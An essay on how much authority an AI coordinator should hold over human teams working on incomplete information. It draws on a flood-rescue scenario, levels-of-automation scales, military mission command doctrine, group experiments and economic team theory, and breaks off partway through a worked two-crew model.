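# Should AI systems direct human teams when no one sees the whole situation?

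## What it means for an AI to direct people who see what it cannot

An AI coordinator is a computer system that divides work among the members of a team and tells the people on it what to do. Its authority is the extent to which those people must follow its decisions, ranging from suggestions they may ignore to binding orders. Dispatchers, project managers and military staffs did this work long before software could, and they faced the same problem of giving directions from one place while the facts turned up in others. People disagree about how much authority such a system should have when its information is incomplete, late, false or out of date.

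Suppose a river has flooded a small town and an AI coordinator is directing two boat crews. Its map of the water and roads is six hours old. It sends crew A to a street of flooded houses and crew B to a school, where people are waiting on the upper floor. Crew B is to ferry them to a road bridge, which they can cross on foot to reach buses on high ground. Then the radio link between crew B and the coordinator fails. Crew B reaches the bridge with its first eleven passengers and finds it gone. The crew can see a church a little way downstream, still dry. The coordinator has just received gauge readings from upriver showing that the ground around the church will be under water in three hours. Without the radio, it can't warn crew B about the church or learn from the crew that the bridge is gone.

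### Partial observability, degraded information and surprise

This condition is called partial observability, meaning that each member of a team, including the coordinator, sees only part of the situation. It arises in ordinary office work as well as in a flood. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI manager that splits an office project into tasks and assigns them to human and AI workers. The paper models this as a game in which every player acts on a private view. The manager has full access to the task chart and chat history, but may have no direct view of the contents of finished documents, the workers' detailed logs or the client's preferences. A worker may see little beyond their own tasks, messages and output. The manager can narrow the gap, for instance by opening a task's output or asking a worker for an update. In the flood, the equivalent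 would be a radio call, which is impossible because the radio is down.

The old map and the dead radio are both cases of degraded information, meaning information that has become missing, delayed, noisy or false since the plan was made. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) gives the everyday example of a program that finds the fastest route between two points but has no information about the accident or storm that makes the route slow or impassable. A coordinator can often detect that information is old or missing, because the map carries a time stamp and a channel that should bring a report every ten minutes has gone silent. False information is harder to detect because it looks the same as accurate information.

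Whether the lost bridge belongs in the same class depends on how the designers built the coordinator. If its map has a field for whether each bridge is open, that field is six hours out of date. If the designers treated bridges as permanent, there is no field to correct, and the loss is a surprise, meaning an event of a kind that the plan, the training data or the rules did not provide for. Cummings calls optimising programs "notoriously brittle" because they can take into account only the variables that someone thought critical at the design stage. They therefore work well in familiar conditions and badly outside them.

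Eisenberg, Seager and Alderson (2019), in *Rethinking Resilience Analytics*, similarly distinguish situational surprise, which is rare but fits what people already believe about how things work, from fundamental surprise, which refutes those beliefs. Nobody can list in advance what to watch for in a fundamental surprise. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Don't Design for Threats, Design for Surprise* traces the distinction to Zvi Lanir's reflections on the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and explains it with a lottery. Losing is a normal event, winning is a situational surprise, and winning without having bought a ticket is a fundamental surprise. The lost bridge is a fundamental surprise to a coordinator in whose model bridges cannot fail, but it may not be one to a crew that has worked floods before.

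A coordinator built on a large language model can take in a plain report such as "the bridge is gone" and plan again, but only if the report reaches it and the system gives the report more weight than its map. Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that even the most advanced machine learning could not respond to fundamental surprise, since new data only adjusts a model within the terms its builders chose, and a person has to rebuild it. They were judging the forecasting and decision software of 2019, and their conclusion is too strong for a coordinator that uses a large language model.

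Degraded information and surprise call for different remedies. Fresher maps, spare radios and wider safety margins help with degraded information, but they do little for a surprise, when somebody on the spot needs permission to drop the plan. Armies prepare for surprise by telling subordinates the commander's intent, the purpose behind the orders. The two problems are also easy to confuse when they occur together. *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, a case study of an incident that contained both kinds, found that timing affected what people learned from it, and that they first explained the incident as a component failure. The broken radio is an obvious explanation for Crew B's silence, and a coordinator that settles for it has no reason to consider the bridge.

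### What the coordinator knows and what the crews know

An AI has to do more than pass messages, because the gauge readings can show dangers that the crews cannot see. A human dispatcher could keep up with two boats, but forty boats, each reporting every ten minutes, send four reports a minute, and any report may change the best plan for other boats. Software can read every report as it arrives and recompute the whole plan, which no person can do at that rate. Crews that act only on what they see can send two boats to the same roof, or land eleven people beside a church that is about to flood.

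Much of what a crew knows is never reported. The helmsman feels the current pulling harder than it did an hour ago. Somebody notices that an old man on board is too cold to go much further. Nobody stops to type this in, and the crew often cannot tell which observations would matter to a coordinator.

People on the scene don't always judge well either. Cummings cites Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice caused the aircraft's instruments to give the pilots false readings. In her account, the pilots lacked the knowledge and expertise to cope with the uncertainty. She also discusses the US Airways flight that ditched in the Hudson River that year. The captain chose to ditch, while the flight computer trimmed the aircraft and worked out the ideal glide speed, which pilots find difficult to hold. An AI coordinator reverses that division of labour, with the machine deciding what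 to do and people carrying it out.

### A ladder of authority

Much of the argument about AI coordinators goes wrong because people have different degrees of authority in mind. Four levels are enough to distinguish them.

| Rung | What the coordinator tells crew B | If crew B does not answer | If crew B disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | The bridge looks like the best place to land people | Nothing follows from the silence; the crew chooses | The crew goes elsewhere and owes no explanation |
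| Recommend with a default | The plan has you landing at the bridge; change it if you need to | The bridge stays in the plan and the buses go there | The crew picks another place and the coordinator replans |
| Assign tasks subject to refusal | Land your passengers at the bridge, or decline and say why | The coordinator counts on the crew to go | The crew declines with a reason and the coordinator finds another way |
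| Give binding orders | Land your passengers at the bridge | The crew must go | The crew must still go, or break the order and answer for it |

All four have counterparts outside the flood. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews experiments that include a simulated aircraft emergency, in which an AI suggested alternative airports to a crew of two, who landed the plane. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) describes a default in which a hospital's AI triage system sets the order of patients and clinicians keep a limited power to change it. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot assigned tasks in a virtual bakery, deciding each round which of two workers would decorate which type of cookie. Machine decisions that people cannot refuse are mostly prohibitions so far, such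 as the train control systems that keep drivers from taking curves too fast, and these require less of people than an order to go somewhere and do something.

Hughes and Habli use a simpler division. They define managing as directing or supervising others from a position of authority, and advising as giving expert help without authority over the recipient. Their boundary falls between the second and third rungs.

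Crew B may have the right to refuse its assignment, but with the radio broken it cannot tell the coordinator. The assignment becomes a binding order if a refusal counts only once the coordinator has acknowledged it, and advice if a crew out of contact may use its own judgement. Somebody has to choose between these rules before the boats leave.

Ladders of this sort come from a scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. In the version that Cummings reprints, the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto. At level 7 it acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at level 10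 it decides everything and ignores the human. Cummings reads the scale mainly as describing who makes the final decision. The scale differs greatly from the four rungs because its computer carries out the action itself, leaving the person to approve or veto, whereas a coordinator acts through people who can see for themselves and can stop the boat.

The scale has drawn criticism for decades, and Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes that remark and objects to the scale's single dimension, which makes it seem that more automation must reduce human control. He wants designers to aim for a high level of both. His objection is useful here because an AI coordinator could automate a great deal, merging every incoming report without human help, and still only advise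 people.

An AI system's level of authority in practice may also differ from its level on paper. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard for equipment that people operate, warns of automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. People then miss problems that the machine failed to flag, and they accept its decisions without checking, even when they have contradictory evidence in front of them. If nobody checks a system's advice, the advice works like an order. *Leading Across the Spectrum* describes the same shift in organisations whose leaders believe that human oversight remains strong while an AI system determines which cases anyone looks at.

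### Three positions

One view is that an AI should only advise. Shneiderman argues that computers are not teammates and should support human activity, with people clearly responsible. He reserves full computer control for certain tasks, such as firing an airbag, where no one has time to intervene. In a 2003 design standard, since updated as Ahlstrom's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016), the FAA told designers that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. Accountability is another reason to leave decisions to people. Kugler and Aichroth (2026), in *AI is Here to Stay*, imagine a future workplace where AI systems hold leadership positions, but they still leave legal and ethical responsibility with humans. If crew B must answer for its eleven passengers, it has a strong claim to choose where they land.

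Others would let an AI direct people wherever it does the job better. Masters and colleagues want a human to set the goals and keep oversight while the AI handles moment-to-moment operations, which would relieve people of the burden of coordination. Human dispatchers also work from old maps, and an AI with poor information may still coordinate better than a person with the same information. On this view, the AI's orders need not be binding everywhere, but its advantage must be measured for each task, and evidence that it does better in calm weather doesn't show that it would do better in a flood.

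The coordinator's authority could also depend on the quality of its information. It might assign tasks while its map is current and the radios work, and only recommend them when reports stop coming in. The FAA's standard is compatible with this, since it allows high levels of automation where uncertainty and risk are low and calls for a way to change who does what. The coordinator can detect an old map from its time stamp and a dead link from silence, but nothing in its data would show the loss of a bridge that its designers assumed would stand. This arrangement should therefore handle degraded information better than unexpected events, unless the crews can lower the coordinator's authority themselves.

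Much of this disagreement is about facts, including how often people are right when they depart from a plan and whether the coordinator could have known their reasons. An equally important question is whether the coordinator becomes less confident when its picture of the situation goes wrong.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Few experiments directly test AI systems that direct people. Hughes and Habli coded 54 experiments on human-AI teams, from papers dated before April 2025. The AI managed others in 2 of them and advised in 32, while people managed in 20 and advised in 4. In 34 of the papers, the team was one person and one AI, so there was no group to coordinate. Their search covered only work that uses the phrase "human-AI team", so it will have missed studies of robot leaders and management software that use other terms. But the imbalance is too large for those omissions to explain.

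An experiment can show cause and effect because the researcher decides which teams get a machine leader and which get a false report, but it is usually less realistic. Chang and colleagues ran their bakery experiment with six people and then with seven, in rounds of at most 30 seconds, and the second worker was software that participants took for a person. Results from so few people can suggest how people react to a machine that hands out work, but they cannot settle how a boat crew would react.

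Simulation avoids the shortage of participants and the danger. Researchers can run the same flood a thousand times and remove a different bridge each time. But simulated crews notice things and disobey only in the ways their designers allowed for, which is a serious limitation when the question is what people see that the coordinator does not. Formal theory is even further removed from real crews. Researchers can use it to prove under which assumptions a badly informed coordinator should still decide, and to identify which quantities are worth measuring, but they still have to measure those quantities in real floods.

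Armies have the longest record of directing people on poor information, and their doctrine records what commanders learned from it. But a captain who has served under a general for years can guess what the general would want, while a crew may not be able to do the same with an AI. In workplaces, from delivery platforms to AI-run shops, researchers can study people who take instructions from software for months with their pay at stake. A laboratory can't reproduce those conditions, but workplaces seldom provide a comparison group. Military use is a hard test of any coordinator because an enemy falsifies information on purpose, but outsiders mostly have to rely on what armed forces choose to publish. Trials of adjustable authority, in which a system's authority rises or falls during the work, bear most directly on the proposal to tie authority to information. They are most informative when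 they include an event that the designers of the trigger for these changes did not foresee.

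## What command doctrine says about leading with poor information

Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide most of how to do it. Western armies teach it as the normal way to lead when the commander cannot see the whole battlefield, so it is the most developed answer to the problem the boat crew faced at the missing bridge.

### From Jena to the current manuals

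Napoleon routed the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. The officers who rebuilt it, among them Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau, came to think that a commander in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did and would respond better if he could decide for himself. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) traces American doctrine to these reforms.

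Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, turned the idea into a method. He didn't expect any plan to hold with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he confined orders to the principal objective and each unit's mission. He wrote in his instructions of 1869, quoted in Small Wars Journal, that "the higher the authority, the shorter and more general will the orders be." Each level below adds the precision it needs. Moltke also warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's work and soon has more than he can do.

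The method had drawbacks from the start. At Spicheren in August 1870, a Prussian division commander attacked a French corps, mistakenly believing it was retreating. Neighbouring units marched toward the gunfire on their own initiative and won the battle for him, but the Prussians lost more men than the French and disrupted the larger encirclement Moltke had planned.

The German army wrote the practice into its regulations in 1888. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* (2023), the first book devoted to it came out in 1895, by the Russian general Karl Woide. He wrote of the "independence" of subordinate leaders; the German term *Auftragstaktik*, which English-speaking armies later translated loosely as "mission command", had not yet been coined. *Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence* (Fazekas, 2023) reports that the historians Robert Citino and Ricardo Herrera believe the *Auftragstaktik*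 that American doctrine describes never existed.

The US Army had its own version by 1905. Its field regulations of that year told officers to avoid detailed instructions when an order would take so long to arrive that the situation might change, or when its writer could not completely predict the conditions in which others would carry it out. These two circumstances correspond closely to degraded information and surprise. In both, officers were to stress the object and leave the means open. Officers who sent orders by horse had little choice about this because, unlike a coordinator with working radios, they could not get fresher information in time.

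According to Fazekas, the modern term officially entered British doctrine in 1995 and US Army doctrine in 2003. The 2019 edition of ADP 6-0 replaced one from 2012 and still appears to be current, although in June 2026 the Army closed the centre that prepared it and moved the centre's responsibilities elsewhere (U.S. Army, *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence*, 2026). The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (1996), or MCDP 6, has changed only once, in 2018, when editors made its wording gender-neutral. Its companion, MCDP 1, *Warfighting*, revised a 1989 manual and clarified the term "commander's intent", according to the Marine Corps Association's *The MCDPs*. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Marines had not updated MCDP 1 since. NATO revised its two main texts on the subject in 2022.

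The US Army and NATO define mission command similarly. The Army describes it as its approach to command and control, one that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". NATO calls it "a philosophy of command that advocates centralized, clear intent with decentralized execution". The Army's phrase "appropriate to the situation" allows a commander to decide that a situation calls for tight control, and much of the later argument is about when it does.

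### How an intent-based order works

The commander begins with the intent, which the Army defines as a "clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the desired end state. It usually has three parts. The purpose is why the operation matters to the command above. The key tasks are what the force as a whole, rather than any one unit, must do, each with its reason. The end state is how things should stand when the operation is over. An intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, because soldiers two levels down have to remember it.

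The order then gives each unit its task, its resources and the few instructions needed to keep units out of each other's way. Subordinates may improvise only to serve the commander's intent. The Marine Corps ranks the intent above the task because events can make a task obsolete while the reason for it still holds.

The Army requires subordinates to use what it calls disciplined initiative when an order no longer fits the situation. They follow the plan until it clearly no longer suits, then weigh whether departing from it would further the commander's intent and whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination with other units. If there is time, they report the change and propose an action, so that the commander can adjust everyone else. If they can't reach the commander, or the chance will be gone before an answer comes, they must depart from the order. Subordinates who are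 unsure whether to ask or act should act, provided the action stays within the intent, and report as soon as possible.

Here are two orders that the flood coordinator could give crew B before it leaves for the school.

| | Detailed order | Intent-based order |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | None given | Get everyone in the school to a place where they are safe overnight and can leave by road |
| Task | Carry eleven people a trip from the school to the road bridge and send them across to the buses | Empty the school before dark; plan to land at the bridge, because the buses are waiting beyond it |
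| End state | None given | Nobody left in the school, every passenger on high ground with a road out |
| Limits | Use no other landing place without permission | Leave nobody on ground that water has cut off, even if it is dry now; keep out of crew A's streets |
| If the order no longer fits | Stop and ask for instructions | Ask by radio; if nobody answers, find another place that meets the end state, and report when you can |

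The radio then fails, and crew B finds the bridge gone. Under the detailed order, the crew calls the coordinator and gets no answer. It can wait at the bridge with eleven cold people, take them back to the school, or break the order. Suppose it breaks the order and takes them to the church, which is the nearest dry building. Its instructions give it no reason to avoid the church. The crew drops off its passengers and goes back for more, and three hours later the water reaches the church. Meanwhile, the coordinator keeps the buses at the bridge.

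Under the intent-based order, the crew has to look for another landing place and rules out the church because water has cut the building off from any road. The crew goes on to the nearest point where a road climbs out of the flood, or returns to the school's upper floor if fuel is short. The order also helps the coordinator. Because it knows what the crew is trying to achieve, it can list the places that would meet the end state and send a bus to the most likely one.

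All of this depended on somebody thinking of the limit about ground cut off by water before the boats left. The gauge readings came in afterwards, so no order written that morning could have included them. Without the limit, even a crew that understood its purpose perfectly might have chosen the church. With it, a crew whose passenger was too cold to travel further might still have decided that a few hours under a roof were worth the risk, without knowing that it had only three hours. Crews can learn what the coordinator wants from a statement of intent, but not what the coordinator has learned since writing it. The Army therefore asks commanders to pass information, as well as intent, down to the lowest possible level. The flood coordinator would do this by sending crews the forecast behind the plan along with the plan.

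An intent-based order also spans more than one rung of the ladder of authority. Its purpose and limits bind the crew, while its choice of landing place is closer to a recommendation with a default.

### Trust, shared understanding and risk

The Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. An AI coordinator could meet several of them about as well as a person. Trials can establish its competence, and a language model can write the commander's intent and mission orders, which are short texts. The Army wants commanders to draft the intent themselves and deliver it face to face where possible, so that subordinates can question it. An AI could answer questions from forty crews at once. Disciplined initiative is mostly up to the crews. Mutual trust, shared understanding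 and risk acceptance are harder for an AI, because the Army describes them as features of a relationship between people.

According to the Army, mutual trust grows slowly out of shared experience and hardship, with few shortcuts. Commanders delegate more to subordinates whose judgement they have seen at work, and subordinates take more initiative when they expect the commander to back them. A crew can come to rely on an AI's water forecasts, but that is only confidence in the forecasts. An AI could also keep a record of how each helmsman's departures from plan turned out and grant latitude accordingly. This is more limited than trust between officers, though it may be more accurate than a colonel's impression. Where units change hands often, the Army has commanders assume a basic level of trust from common training and doctrine alone, and the same allowance could help AI-led crews.

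Shared understanding depends on common schooling, a common vocabulary and practice together, and the Army warns that it is perishable. The Marine Corps compares its best form to a jazz band whose members improvise without losing cohesion. In a short story that opens the Marine Corps manual, a helicopter pilot spots an enemy armoured column in an area that nobody was watching closely because planners had thought it impassable. He lands beside an infantry captain he knows from a military course. The captain believes the unlikely report because he knows the pilot. They recall a map exercise from the course and within minutes sketch a new plan for a battalion. A crew that has just met its AI coordinator has no such shared history with it. Joint exercises would build some, but a software update that changed how the coordinator behaves could undo that overnight.

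Risk acceptance is the hardest of the three. The Army expects commanders to stand by subordinates who make mistakes in good faith, and holds that a commander may delegate authority but never responsibility. An AI coordinator has no career to lose, so its promise to stand by a crew means nothing unless a named human official agrees to honour it. The official would have to agree before the boats go out, in case crew B departs from its orders and a passenger dies.

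The Army also treats command as personal: "an individual person commands, not an organization or a headquarters." An AI coordinator could not be a commander under that rule, but it could be something like a staff officer, who in Marine doctrine has only the authority that the commander delegates. The Marines warned in 1996 against replacing "the person who can think with the machine that cannot". That description of machines is outdated now that AI systems plan and reason well, but better reasoning does not settle who is accountable for the result.

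### Needing less information

The military historian Martin van Creveld set out the general argument for mission command in *Command in War* (1985). A commander who lacks the information a task requires can gather and process more, using more reports, more channels and a larger headquarters. Or he can reorganise the task so that his force needs less information, by splitting it into parts and giving each to a unit that can handle it semi-independently. Van Creveld compared armies from antiquity to Vietnam and concluded that reorganising the task had generally worked better. He recommended low decision thresholds, meaning that people as far down the hierarchy as possible should have the right to decide without asking. His main warning was the American headquarters in Vietnam, which demanded so much data that the people who had to use it were swamped.

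The Marine Corps reasons similarly. It contrasts mission command with "detailed" command, in which information goes up to the top and orders come back down. Detailed command reacts slowly and works poorly when any part of that path breaks. The Marines write that with mission command, "we reduce the degree of certainty that we need".

Both van Creveld and the U.S. Marine Corps want headquarters to keep watching events. Van Creveld favoured the "directed telescope", a trusted officer or a sensor that the commander points at one critical spot to get a report free of the usual delays and distortions. The Marine Corps, which credits him for the idea in its notes, cautions that commanders lose their subordinates' trust if the subordinates take the telescope for spying. The same caution applies to a drone hovering over a rescue boat.

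Stephen Bungay, a historian and business consultant, applied Moltke's ideas to management in *The Art of Action* (2011). He sorted the ways plans go wrong into three gaps. The knowledge gap is the difference between what planners would like to know and what they do know. The alignment gap is the difference between what they want people to do and what people actually do. The effects gap is the difference between what they expect those actions to achieve and what the actions actually achieve. In the flood, the coordinator's ignorance of the missing bridge is a knowledge gap, and a landing at the church is an alignment gap. If crew B delivered everyone to the bridge on time and the buses then stuck in the mud, that would be an effects gap.

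Managers tend to respond to these gaps with more data, more detailed instructions and tighter controls, and Bungay thinks each response makes matters worse. He would have leaders state only their intent, have each level explain back how it plans to carry that intent out, and let people adjust as results come in. Explaining back would suit an AI coordinator well, because it takes a crew half a minute and would expose a misunderstanding while the crew could still be reached by radio.

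How far this argument applies to AI depends on why extra information does harm. The headquarters van Creveld describes were overwhelmed because people had to read, sort and relay everything. An AI that reads every report as it arrives avoids most of that problem, which badly weakens one reason for deciding locally. But communication links still fail, crews still leave much of what they notice unreported, and more data of the usual kind cannot make up for something missing from the coordinator's model. The case for deciding locally is therefore strongest where communications or the coordinator's model are weak, and weaker where the only difficulty is the number of reports.

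### What armies keep centralized

The US Army names three operations that may need tighter central control: breaching an obstacle with several kinds of troops, landing troops by helicopter, and crossing a river. In each, many units must act together in a limited time, and a unit that improvises can disrupt the timing for the rest. The Marines also include procedural and technical tasks among those that may need tighter control. The Army varies control within a single operation too. A helicopter assault needs exact coordination in the air and on landing, but much less once the troops are moving on the ground. Even in a tightly controlled operation, the Army expects initiative when an order no longer makes sense.

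The same distinction applies in the flood. If forty boats have to pass through one narrow channel, somebody should set the order, because a crew that picks its own moment puts others at risk. But the crew at the school should decide which door to use.

The best-known criticism of mission command as a general rule comes from inside the US military. In *The Trouble with Mission Command*, Hill and Niemi (2017) argue that the Army assumes it should decentralize, when it should first ask who understands the situation best. They distinguish situational awareness, which is knowing what is happening, from situational understanding, which is knowing why it is happening and what to do about it. In their view, technology is making awareness easier to get, but understanding remains rare. The person who has it may be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away. Their alternative, "flexive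 command", gives each decision to whoever can make the best choice in time for it to matter.

They suggest that a commander ask how quickly decisions follow one another, how hard the problems are, how much effort it takes to pass information accurately and on time, and how much political or strategic damage a failure would do.

There is more reason to delegate control when decisions must be fast, communications are poor, many operations run at once, or nobody can transmit the local detail. There is more reason to centralize it when the risk is strategic, problems are difficult, learning takes substantial resources, or there are few operations. Hill and Niemi illustrate central control with Apollo 13, whose astronauts could not devise a replacement air filter by themselves and needed the engineers on the ground. They illustrate delegation with Normandy in 1944, where a single soldier thought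 of fitting tanks with steel prongs to break through hedgerows, his local commander let him try it, and the army then made it standard.

Hill and Niemi also dispute the history. They argue that the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple worked because nobody inside the formation made independent decisions, and that Gustavus Adolphus won battles by putting massed musket fire under higher control. They respond to the claim that no technology has ever overcome the fog of war by adding the word "yet". They reply that "defeat and death are even worse" when officers complain that close control hurts morale.

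Their four questions are better than a fixed preference for centralizing or delegating decisions, and they suit an AI coordinator well, since it could answer some of them continuously from its own data. But giving a decision to whoever understands the situation best requires knowing who that is, and a coordinator with a wrong map will tend to pick itself. Crew B has the better view of the bridge and the coordinator has the better view of the church, but neither can find this out while the radio is dead. Expecting information to keep improving also looks less safe than it did in 2017. In a 2026 doctrine note, presented in a video by DVIDS (the US military's media service), the Army tells units to break up large command posts into small dispersed ones because surveillance and long-range weapons have made the large ones a liability.

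Good information can also mislead a commander. In a second strand of the Marine manual's story, a battalion commander follows his platoons as green symbols on a screen. He zooms in and orders one of them up a gully that looks like a perfect approach. The gully is full of thorn bushes, and the platoon's leading squad has already found a better route less than 200 yards ahead. The lieutenant must hack through the thorns or answer for disobedience. The story is fiction written to make a point, but it is believable that a commander who sees exact positions on a screen could fail to realize that the screen doesn't show undergrowth.

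Some officers see the same thing in real headquarters. T2COM's *Mission Command*, a set of research summaries from the US Army's training command, includes a 2025 thesis by Major Salvatore Corrado. In his account, senior commanders who watch live data feel compelled to step in when a junior departs even slightly from what they expect. As the juniors lose trust, they also lose the habit of making decisions. Captain Esther Yoon argued in 2021 that tying every platform to one operations centre spreads responsibility across a large staff and makes individuals averse to risk. Other officers in the collection disagree and expect shared data to help subordinates act alone. These are professional arguments, and the summaries include no data on how often commanders intervened or what happened when they did. An AI coordinator that recomputed its plan every minute and corrected each boat that left its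 track would have the same effect on the crew, even though it would not be acting out of anxiety.

### Experiments with scattered facts

ELICIT, a laboratory game sponsored by the US Department of Defense, tests part of this. Seventeen players try to work out who will carry out a fictional terrorist attack, against what target, where and when. The experimenters deal out 68 short facts, four to each player, in stages over the first ten minutes. No player can solve the problem alone, so they have to share facts. In the hierarchical version, one coordinator sits above four teams of four. Each team works on one of the four questions, and its members see only what their own team has posted. In the decentralized version, which the researchers call an "edge" organization, nobody is in charge and everyone can see everything.

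One series of ELICIT experiments varied both trust and structure, which interacted strongly. Groups could do well without high trust, and a rigid hierarchy substantially hurt performance because it kept groups from benefiting from the trust they had. These results somewhat support the Army's pairing of trust with decentralization, but count against its insistence that trust is essential.

The result applies only partly to an AI coordinator. The two versions of the game differ both in who is in charge and in who can see what, so if the hierarchy does poorly, the cause may be mainly the limits on what teams can share, rather than the coordinator's authority. An AI could show every crew every report and still give binding orders. ELICIT players also look for a fixed answer. They do not have to move boats that could collide, and in the standard game no fact goes out of date.

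A much larger experiment suggests the opposite about that last condition. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration:exploitation problems* describes how 1,620 people in communication networks worked on problems whose established, correct solution later stopped being accurate. Centralized networks helped groups abandon the old answer for a very different one. People at the edge had to share information through those at the core, which kept them from talking each other back into the consensus. Forty boat crews on an open channel could likewise convince one another that a familiar bridge is still there after it is gone.

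This experiment centralized the flow of messages, and ELICIT's hierarchy restricted who could see them. Neither tested orders that people had to carry out, but they show that who talks to whom is a separate design choice from who decides. An AI coordinator could collect each crew's observations privately, before the crews heard from one another, and still let the crews choose the landing places.

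### How far the historical cases go

Armies mostly defend mission command with examples chosen to support it. According to the foreword to Finney and Klug (2016), in *Mission Command in the 21st Century*, an Army anthology, its contemporary examples are meant "to highlight the effectiveness of mission command". ADP 6-0 describes the American paratroopers whom high winds scattered across Sicily in July 1943. Small groups attacked the nearest enemy, cut communications and set up roadblocks, and some German reports overstated their numbers tenfold. The Army does not say how many groups attacked and died without effect. The case also makes initiative look especially effective because the disorder itself confused the enemy, an advantage that forty rescue crews all acting on their own in a flood would not have.

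Failures of mission command are easy to find. Hill and Niemi note that George Custer was exercising it when he led his men to destruction at the Little Bighorn. War on the Rocks describes a commander in Korea whose initiative first destroyed the invading North Korean army and then led to the longest retreat in American military history. Doctrine can make such failures too easy to explain away, because an officer who departs from orders is credited with disciplined initiative if he wins but can be said to have misread the commander's intent if he loses.

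The doctrine's long use is weaker evidence that it works than it looks, because armies have often taught it without practising it. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". Finney and Klug concluded that the force as a whole neither fully understood nor fully practised it. The US Army's wars under the doctrine are therefore not clean tests of it. The agreement among Western armies isn't independent confirmation either, since the Americans borrowed from the Germans, and NATO drew on the Americans and the British. The history in the manuals serves mainly to give the doctrine a pedigree, and the Army handled it carelessly, dating the battle of Jena to 1809 instead of 1806.

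Command doctrine offers the considered judgement of people who have led others on bad information with lives at stake. It is good evidence of which problems arise and which remedies practitioners find workable, but poor evidence of how often a subordinate who departs from the plan turns out to be right. Anyone deciding how much authority to give an AI needs that figure most. Estimating it would require a record of every occasion on which a subordinate could have departed from an order, including the many on which the subordinate obeyed, and the outcome of each. Armies have rarely been able to keep such a record in battle. An AI coordinator could start one by logging its orders, the crews' replies and the results, beginning with the first flood it handles.

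## Theory of when a poorly informed coordinator should decide

Economists have studied groups like the boat crews since the 1950s under the name of team theory. Jacob Marschak introduced the theory, and he and Roy Radner set it out in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as several decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. Because nobody on such a team shirks, lies or pursues a private aim, any avoidable loss comes from people not knowing what their colleagues know.

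Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, gives the general form of the problem. Everyone knows beforehand how likely the various conditions are. Each member then learns something about the actual conditions and makes a decision. The designer has to choose, in advance, a rule for each member that determines what they do based on what they see, and the rules together have to make the expected result as good as possible. No rule may depend on information its user won't have. "Land at the church unless the ground there will flood within three hours" fails this test for a crew without a radio, because only the coordinator has the forecast.

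In Arrow's example, several managers each hold a stock of one resource and know only their own stock. A joint product needs equal amounts of every resource, so anything a manager sends beyond the smallest contribution is wasted, while anything held back has a less valuable use at home. Arrow proves that every manager should send everything they have, up to a common ceiling. If there are two managers whose stocks are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, and a unit kept at home is worth a quarter of a unit of the joint product, the best ceiling is 50.

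Arrow next lets the centre receive imperfect signals about the stocks. The centre uses them to recalculate the ceiling and sends the new number to the managers, who each still decide from the stock they have on hand. If the signals rule out any stock below 60, the ceiling in the two-manager case rises to 80. Managers must follow the centre's instruction, which governs how they use their local information.

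### Two crews and one coordinator

A small model with invented numbers illustrates when orders do better than local judgement. It does not describe any real rescue service.

Crew A and crew B each choose a time to deliver their passengers to a bus stop. Call the chosen times a1 and a2, in hours after noon, and call the times that would best suit each crew's own street t1 and t2. The two ideal times are independent of each other, with mean 0 and variance 1, so a street is typically about an hour off noon. The same buses serve both crews, which makes it costly to arrive far apart. The total loss is

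(a1 − t1)² + (a2 − t2)² + k(a1 − a2)²

where k is the cost of falling out of step. When k is 0 the crews have no need of each other. When k is 1, a gap of one hour between the crews costs as much as one crew arriving an hour from its ideal time.

Each crew sees only its own t. The coordinator sees neither, but it has a signal about each street that explains a share r of the variance. The signal ranges from worthless at r = 0 to perfect at r = 1.

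With complete information, each crew would go at a weighted average of the two ideal times, with weight (1 + k)/(1 + 2k) on its own. The expected loss would be 2k/(1 + 2k), or 0.67 at k = 1. Some loss would remain because the two streets have different ideal times.

The coordinator now gives binding orders. Its best estimate of each t captures a share r of the variance, and it can handle that share as well as anyone with complete information. The orders don't reflect the remaining share, 1 − r, so each crew bears it in full. The expected loss is 2(1 − r) + 2rk/(1 + 2k), which simplifies to 2[1 − r(1 + k)/(1 + 2k)].

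Suppose instead that there is no coordinator, but both crews understand the shared goal. Neither knows the other's ideal time, so each moves only a fraction c of the way from noon to its own. The expected loss, 2(1 − c)² + 2kc², is smallest when c = 1/(1 + k), where it equals 2k/(1 + k). At k = 1, a crew whose ideal time is two o'clock goes at one o'clock.

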